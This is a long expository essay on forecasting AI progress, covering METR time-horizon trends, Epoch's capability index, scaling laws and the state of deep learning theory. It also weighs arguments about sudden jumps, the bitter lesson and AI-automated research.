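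The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's earlier set of 170 tasks and 89 days with the new set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

When Farmer and Lafond tested forecasting methods on past technology costs, longer records gave better forecasts. That would favour forecasting AI from the trend since 2019. But the technologies they tested had mostly stable rates of progress. If the pace of AI changed in 2024, including the older data would make a forecast worse.

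### What METR found a year later

The first new evidence did little to separate the forecasts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. By then the slowest trend implied a horizon of about 7 hours and the fastest about 9. METR estimated 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on its ability. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact.

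In March METR (2026) described a mistake in how it had fitted its curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If the full 20% reduction applied to Opus 4.5, the three forecasts would fall to about 16, 29 and 73 hours. In May METR added Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR therefore needed longer tasks, and in November it published results from a new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (k = 2.3).

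If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast from the trend since 2023 was almost exactly right. The forecast from the trend since 2019 was too low by a factor of two, and the one from the trend since 2024 was too high by slightly more than that. This check is rough because the forecasts and the result come from different sets of tasks. It also gives no general reason to prefer the trend since 2023, and a forecaster in 2025 could not have known that it would do best.

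### How reliable the time horizon is

As of January, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the other times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this and other uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

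If METR overestimated every human time by 50%, every time horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people. The human times for harder tasks would then be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and AI would be improving faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

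Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

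Leading models passed through that easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling time of about 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days. Each comparison uses only two models, but the difference suggests that the 89-day trend was partly a result of the scale.

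Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to tell us much about real work, and that its human testers were a small and biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are unusually tidy, since a computer must be able to score them and they seldom involve other people.

METR's November tests included less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's doubling time would still apply to untidy tasks if AI were worse at them by a constant factor, but not if the gap is widening.

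### Why AI's rate is not comparable with a solar panel's

Optical communication, the fastest-improving of the 28 technological domains that Benson and Magee measured, had a k of 0.65. METR's figures for AI are two to more than four times as high, but they are based on time horizons, which leave out cost, while most of the older rates describe performance per dollar or per kilogram. A time horizon can therefore rise because a company has found a better method or because it has spent much more money.

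Prices allow a closer comparison. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined what developers charge for models that reach a fixed score on a test. It found that this price had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. These rates correspond to a k of 2.2 to 6.8, with a median of 3.9.

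Those rates are far above anything in the older data, but the cost of useful work has probably fallen more slowly. Developers can train a small, cheap model to do well on a familiar test without making it equally good at other things. Epoch also measured the price of a fixed amount of text, but newer models often write much more before they give an answer. The price records cover only a few years.

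METR has proposed a measure that does include cost, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget, the AI system would achieve more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that estimates in a trial with six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Nobody has yet measured how fast this figure is growing.

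### More computing and better methods

Companies can improve AI by using more computing power or by using the same amount more efficiently. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- or fivefold a year, which is a k of about 1.5. Some of that growth came from cheaper chips, but much came from higher spending.

Estimates of efficiency vary more. Researchers usually measure how much less computing developers need each year to reach the same performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computing needed for one image recognition task had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months (a k of about 0.5). For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about 8 months in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months (a k of 1.0, with a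 range of 0.6 to 1.7).

The effects of efficiency and computing multiply, so their values of k add. With k at 1.5 a year for computing and 1.0 for efficiency, the combined rate was 2.5, and efficiency accounted for about 40% of it. Across Ho and colleagues' interval for efficiency, that share ranges from 28% to 53%.

Gains from better methods and gains from more computing may be harder to separate than this calculation implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models. They could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from methods that help more as models get larger, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. If so, developers got much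 of the gain from better methods only because they were also buying more computing.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware, so the gains don't come from spending on bigger machines. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements over about two years cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes, a 33-fold gain. That is a k of about 1.7, at the top of Ho and colleagues' range, though for one small model and one narrow goal.

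METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work. Two leading contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. This fits Nelson's point that cheap testing can partly replace theory.

Methods seem to have mattered more after 2024. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. The leading score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to 25% since January. Developers had begun to make extensive use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Reinforcement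 learning and letting a model work longer on each answer both use additional computing, so total computing rose even when the main training run stayed the same size.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its zero point is arbitrary, so percentage growth in the index is meaningless, but the number of points gained each year can be compared. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

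The earlier rate must have been about 8 points a year. A forecast that extended it from April 2024 would have been about 12 points too low by December 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the forecast would have understated that horizon by a factor of about five.

The same rule converts 8 points a year into a doubling time of about seven and a half months, and 15 points into four months. These are close to METR's figures for the earlier and later periods. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely on tasks with answers a computer can check, and developers have become much better at training models for such tasks. A change that helped mainly with those tasks would make both curves steeper.

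AI progress may have accelerated a second time in late 2025. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. It thought the company's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026.

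Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also depends on analytic choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across those choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

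Naam thinks part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The 2024 break is better established than Anthropic's acceleration because it appears in public results from many companies.

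### Whether the curve should flatten

No technology can improve exponentially forever. Many people therefore expect AI's progress to follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. They disagree about whether there is good reason to expect progress to level off soon.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that people tend to predict far too early that a trend will level off. For some countries, the United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, but they kept falling. The annual World Energy Outlook repeatedly forecast that growth in solar installations would slow, but it did not. Early in 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model did much better than their curve implied.

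*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* selected those cases because the forecasts of flattening failed. Extending the early trends in airspeed, laser intensity and fusion would have produced forecasts that were too high, some of them enormously so. The paper's examples show that a forecaster cannot assume a slowdown is imminent, but they don't show how often one is.

METR gives a mathematical reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to its data. The usual formula is

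q = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the time at which q reaches half of it. While q is far below L, this is almost the same as L · exp(−kt₀) · exp(kt). The early data reveal only the product L · exp(−kt₀), so a low ceiling that is close in time and a high one that is far away fit equally well. Tiny changes in the data can then produce completely different estimates of L.

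The same fact weakens the argument for extending the exponential. On an S-shaped curve, the growth rate is k(1 − q/L), where k is the initial growth rate, q the current level and L the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has therefore fallen by just 10%, and METR's measurements are too noisy to show such a small change. If the horizon initially doubled every four months, it would go from a tenth of its ceiling to half in about a year, and its growth rate would by then be half the initial rate. An exponential could therefore fit the data well up to now even if growth is about to slow markedly over the next year.

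*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law to people who do not know what drives a trend. Under this law, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the paper's version, a trend of age s has an s / (s + x) chance of continuing for at least x more years. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, the trend is seven years old, so it has a 7/9 (78%) chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

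That figure depends heavily on the starting date. The essay says to measure a trend's age from its last change. If the pace changed in April 2024, as Epoch found, the present trend was less than three years old in December 2026, and the chance of another change within two years is about 43%. The rule also does not predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

A better argument for a slowdown starts with developers' inputs. If computing grew by a third a year instead of four- or fivefold, its k would fall from 1.5 to 0.3. Even if methods kept improving at the same rate, the combined total would grow about half as fast. Methods might slow too, if many of them help only in larger models. Bloom and colleagues' work on chips shows how a steady trend can hide a rapid increase in effort, and AI developers have increased their spending much faster than chip makers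 did.

People who expect fast progress to continue can reply that spending is still growing and that the gains of 2025 did not depend on larger training runs. According to Infobae, METR looked for obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. METR had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its view of the obstacles several times during the investigation.

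Other sceptics argue that people read too much into METR's curve, without claiming that it will flatten. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low standard and that the chart covers only software tasks. He also attributes much of the recent improvement to tools around the language models, such as programs that run and check code.

Naam supports this view with data from the companies. He estimates that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks lasting about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. Horizons derived from Epoch's index were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR's testers may take up to ten times as long as experts who know a project, but accounting for that would still leave the index-based horizons three or four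 times as long as Naam's estimates. Naam adds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied.

His figures are closer to ordinary work than METR's, but they depend on which tasks researchers choose to give an AI system. As models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which could keep the success rate level. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. The slow growth at OpenAI covers only a few months, so it is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. It is still a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as a forecast of what AI can do in a workplace.

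### How forecasts of AI have scored

Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good high school history essay. Scott Alexander scored the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found six predictions too early and six too late. The researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

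Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with the same wording but mostly different researchers responding. This time, all nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023 came earlier than the median forecast, and eight fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence intervals. AI had reached some of them before the survey. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after it, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

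Alexander suggests that many of the researchers had no detailed model of progress and named a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. Over the six years between the two surveys, the median expected date was pushed back by about three years. Anyone who always says "six years from now" will eventually be right, so the 2016 forecasts may have done well partly by luck.

Experienced forecasters also found AI hard to predict. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts were more accurate than those from a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but their advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. The AI questions may just have been harder.

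More recent forecasts have missed in both directions. According to Naam, the fast scenario in *AI 2027*, a set of forecasts from 2025, had AI completing by late 2026 software tasks that take people months, while METR's estimate at that time was about a week. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at Anthropic accelerated several months earlier than *AI 2027* expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

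Trends are least useful for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. Erdil (2025) argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works fairly well once models have some basic ability at a task, but leads forecasters to imagine future AI as a better version of the present kind. In a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would be most productive where programmers could specify a procedure in advance. Language models later learned many tasks for which nobody had written a procedure. The AI researcher Andrew Ng left programming, mathematics and image generation out of a 2016 article on what AI could do.

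For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows that the ability is physically possible and gives a rough idea of how much computing it needs. He assumed that finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's would take between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ calculations in total, with success equally likely at each tenfold step. If developers increased their cumulative computing 1,000-fold by 2030, they would cover three of the fifteen steps, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true figure should be significantly higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

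The calculation doesn't assume that AI will keep its present strengths and weaknesses, but its answer depends almost entirely on the assumption about equal steps. The chance by 2030 could be well over half if the right algorithm were much more likely to lie near the start of the range, and would be close to zero if it lay near the end. The estimate also can't be tested against a series of past results, as a trend in costs can.

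## How well deep learning is understood and what better theory might change

Almost all current AI depends on deep learning. Engineers build a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a computer gradually changes those numbers until the network's outputs fit its training data. The engineers know exactly what the computer does at each step, because they wrote the procedure, and they can predict some kinds of performance well. But they mostly cannot explain why the procedure produces such capable systems, and they can design improvements from theory alone for only a few parts of it.

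### Predicting average error

A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a large collection of text. Its average error, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data and computing power. Researchers call the formulas for this pattern scaling laws.

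The most widely used one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

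Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants again from Hoffmann's published graphs:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
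|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D, so the imaginary model needs 100 times as much as Chinchilla. Its total loss is only 4% lower because most of the loss is unavoidable, but the avoidable part falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. On this formula, halving the avoidable loss takes about 50 times as much computing power, or roughly two and a half years of growth at the four- or fivefold annual rate that Epoch estimated in 2024.

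### How researchers corrected the formula

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use extra computing power mostly to train larger models. With ten times as much computing power, a developer following their advice would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of 3.2 for the same tenfold increase.

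They tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much computing as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. According to the corrected formula, a model with the right balance of parameters and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the computing.

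Sources differ about why the 2020 advice was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to results taken early in training, before the models had finished improving. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that traced it to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and adjusted the training settings of small models.

The 2022 paper contained a mistake too. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the constants in Hoffmann's formula implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team's other two methods pointed to about 20 and Chinchilla was trained on 20. The software that fitted the formula had stopped too early. It had also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu's new constants bring the ratio back to about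 20.

Researchers found both errors by measuring more carefully. No theory could have predicted the correct exponents. The ratio of 20 is also specific to one goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run.

Even loss becomes harder to predict far outside the measured range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened between the models used to fit it and the models whose loss it predicted.

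### From average error to abilities

A developer who can predict a model's loss still does not know what the model will be able to do. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from about 1% to 36%. A test that scores only completed tasks would show almost no ability and then a sudden jump, even though the model's success rate on each step improved steadily.

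Scoring each step separately can make such jumps more predictable, but performance on some tasks remains hard to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes 28 tasks that did not follow a simple trend. Larger models did worse on some of them, while scores on others rose and fell or showed no pattern. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls it a challenge to predict task performance reliably.

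Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when their designs differ. So a developer could test one model and know roughly what a cheaper model with the same data and loss could do. But developers cannot use this to predict abilities at a loss no model has yet reached. The scaling formula also leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now add after the main training run.

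### Explaining why it works

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues call present understanding "primitive". They write that engineers found most training methods by trial and error and that theory has little influence on everyday practice. Their account of how much theorists know is unusually useful because they are theorists themselves and optimistic about their field.

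Researchers still do not know why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponents. Some attribute the power law to the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Others think that language contains many separate patterns, a few common and most rare, and that larger models learn more of the rare ones. Network design and the training method may also matter.

One way to test such explanations is to predict an exponent before training any models. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present what they say is the first theory to do this for modern language models. They measure how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier it becomes to guess the next token when the model sees more of the preceding text. From these two quantities they calculate how fast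 loss should fall as data increases, with no adjustable constants. Their predictions closely matched experiments on simple children's stories and text from Wikipedia. The theory covers only cases where a shortage of data limits the model, and both collections of text are tiny by commercial standards. Simon and colleagues count it as progress but say that no theory can yet predict the exponents reliably in realistic conditions.

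Theorists have explained some smaller puzzles more fully. During training, the computer changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to a setting called the learning rate, η (eta). Picture the loss as a valley with curvature s, and let x be the distance from the bottom. After one step the distance is

(1 − ηs) × x

If the curvature s is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In experiments where each step uses all the training data, the steepest curvature typically rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. Overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, which explains why the curvature stops rising at this value, but theorists can't fully explain why it rises in the first place.

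Theory has been most useful in practice for choosing settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers must fix before training. Mathematical rules now let them find good values on a small model and adjust them for a large one, which saves expensive tests. This is design on paper, but the task may be an easy one. Lourie and colleagues found that large models are much less sensitive to these settings than small ones, and suggest that this is why many different rules work reasonably well.

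Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within a decade, including why some training methods consistently beat simpler ones and what kind of simplicity, if any, networks tend toward. They remain confident partly because researchers can now quickly check a proposed theory against real networks, which earlier theorists could not do.

### Reading a model's internal workings

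Other researchers study models after training, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. They look for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form, and then trace how the network combines these patterns to produce an answer. They have found many convincing examples in large models. A successful account explains how a particular model performs a particular task, but not why training produced that mechanism.

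Simon and colleagues describe the field as still "largely a qualitative science" that depends on people's judgment of what a pattern means. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanism. They often assume that each pattern corresponds to a single direction in the network's activity, or that only a few patterns matter for any one input, without knowing when either assumption is true. They are also split between those who hope for a complete explanation and those who want tools for fixing specific problems.

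Interpretability researchers therefore cannot yet use general principles to identify why a language model performs poorly and say how to redesign it, as Whitcomb did for the F-102.

### Cheap tests and their limits

On Nelson's account, progress requires only that people can try variations, judge them reliably and copy the best, so AI's rapid progress despite such weak theory is less surprising. Deep learning meets these conditions unusually well, and much better than teaching or medicine does. A program can record every parameter and error during training, a test score takes seconds to calculate, and anyone with the code can reproduce a successful change exactly.

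Off-line testing is useful only if its results hold outside the laboratory. For AI, this means that a change that helps a small model must also help a large one, and often it does not. Lourie and colleagues tried to find out why, using models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in less than an hour on one chip. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find a dependable scaling law. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Only about 8% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

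Earlier researchers may therefore have given up on small experiments because they tried too few settings. Lourie and colleagues used their method to decide where in a network to place a step that rescales the numbers passing through it. They got the same answer that engineers had already reached, which had taken the field years to settle. Correctly predicting an answer that nobody yet knew would be stronger evidence. Their largest model was also about 260 times smaller than Chinchilla, and they warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate.

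Other methods are hard to test cheaply because their benefits appear mainly in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale, so a researcher who tried them only on a small model might have discarded them. Developers now spend more on experiments than on a model's final training run, partly because small tests are unreliable.

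Testing is slower still for long tasks. Researchers need about 25 independent tasks to estimate a success rate near 50% with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If each task takes a person a week, timing one person on each takes about half a year of work. The model may finish sooner, but on a project that depends on customers or laboratory results, it still has to wait for them.

Open-ended work is hard to score. Experts disagree about whether a research question is worth asking or a philosophical argument is good, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to impress them without getting better at the work. METR found that AI-designed evaluations were useless to its staff, and designing evaluations is work of this kind. If Nelson is right, progress should be rapid in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and slower where people can't agree on a score.

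### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes thinks the largest gain will come from a different kind of AI that learns as the human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that once such an AI can do anything impressive, researchers will need 0 to 30 more person-years of work to make it better than people at essentially everything. That work might take two years at most. *AI 2027*, by contrast, implies that the same progress would take millions of person-years. Byrnes also expects that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch.

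Byrnes argues from biology that the brain's learning method must be simple enough for researchers to find. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome, which is fairly small, and much of the outer brain consists of roughly the same circuit repeated about 100 million times. People have used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed.

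He then explains why a brain-like system would seem useless until shortly before it became powerful. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so they become useful early. A brain-like system would have to learn almost everything on its own, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more.

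Byrnes also thinks that once researchers know in outline how the brain learns, they will be able to use the details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to fix whatever still doesn't work. Of the views in current debates, this comes closest to the claim that AI's best progress has to wait for a theory.

The AlphaZero comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner. AlphaZero could learn from millions of games, while an AI learning to run a company would get far fewer results, and more slowly. A short genome shows only that the instructions are compact. Evolution took a very long time to find them, and a compact method could still be hard to discover or to reproduce on a computer.

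Byrnes reasonably asks people who expect gradual progress to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it below superhuman ability through hundreds of person-years of research. He cannot think of one, but slow feedback from the real world is a plausible candidate, at least for long projects. He also concedes that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

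The forecast also depends on his belief that language models will never reach this level themselves, but he doesn't defend that belief. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. By late 2026 models could complete week-long tasks, which is some evidence against him, but those tasks had much clearer goals than building a company.

### Many small gains

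Other researchers expect new ideas to add to a long series of modest improvements. Their favourite example is the NanoGPT speedrun, where 82 changes increased training speed by an average of about 4% each. No single insight was responsible for the overall gain, and the contributors did not need a general theory of deep learning. If most AI progress is like this, a brain-like approach would also start out inefficient and need years of similar work.

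Byrnes disputes this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. Excluding the transformer and the correct choice of settings, he estimates that better learning methods have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Engineers have gained more by fitting programs to particular chips, but these gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. One 9% improvement in the speedrun came just from installing a newer version of a software library.

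He checks his figures against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a reduction of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

This shows his account is possible, but he chose the last three factors to fit the total. He also acknowledges he has no experience training language models.

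*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computing developers needed to match earlier models fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This is much higher than Byrnes's estimate, partly because it includes training done after a model has learned from text. Byrnes puts those methods in a separate category that he does not try to measure. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that he should measure them, because they let a small model do what only a larger one could do before. The objection seems right if the aim is to forecast abilities, but Byrnes's narrower measure is more useful for asking how much people have improved the basic method of learning.

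Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain came from methods that help more as computing grows, which is a problem for both sides. Suppose the transformer was 5 times as efficient as the older design on 2018 computers and 50 times as efficient on 2025 computers. A researcher comparing the two years would record a tenfold improvement in methods, even if nobody had a new idea in between.

If this is right, a big idea can produce gradual progress. The transformer was a major design change, but developers got most of its benefit over several years, as they bought more chips. A better theory might lead to another such design without causing the sudden jump that Byrnes expects. He would reply that a brain-like AI needs so little computing power that developers would not have to wait for more.

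### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that human insight is what AI needs. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods using more computing eventually beat those systems. Chess programmers tried to encode how experts think, but the program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on searching an enormous number of moves. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and image recognition. Sutton recommended search and learning because both keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

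Sutton's lesson is mainly about knowledge of a subject, such as what makes a good chess position. Knowing why learning works is different, because researchers could use it to build better general methods. The work on Chinchilla, for example, helped developers train better models with the same amount of computing, without adding any facts about language. Sutton's argument is therefore weaker evidence against developing a theory of deep learning than against programming human expertise into systems by hand.

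Even knowledge of a subject has remained useful in some cases. DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaFold 2 around what biologists knew about protein evolution. If Byrnes is right that better data explains an eightfold saving in nanochat, much of that saving came from people choosing educational text over ordinary web pages. Sutton could answer that these advantages will disappear as computing grows, and his historical cases support him. But his lesson depends on computing continuing to get cheaper. If computing grew more slowly, developers would have more reason to look for insight.

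### AI systems as researchers

AI systems might eventually do this research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks what would happen if they could do all of it while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

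In a simplified version of this argument, let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the amount of research that AI can do rises in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. When r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating. When r is 1, the pace stays constant. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

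Forethought estimates that software efficiency has doubled about every six months and that this is probably faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. But developers were also buying far more computing power over those years. If most of the gain came from methods that help more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, r could be much lower once the supply of chips is fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that such methods could support an argument on either side.

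A shortage of chips would also limit experiments, since twice as many AI researchers cannot run twice as many tests on the same hardware. Forethought replies that more efficient methods reduce the computing power each test needs. This helps only if tests that use little computing power are informative. Lourie and colleagues' results give some reason to think they can be, at least for questions about a network's design. The team expects research on training data to need different techniques.

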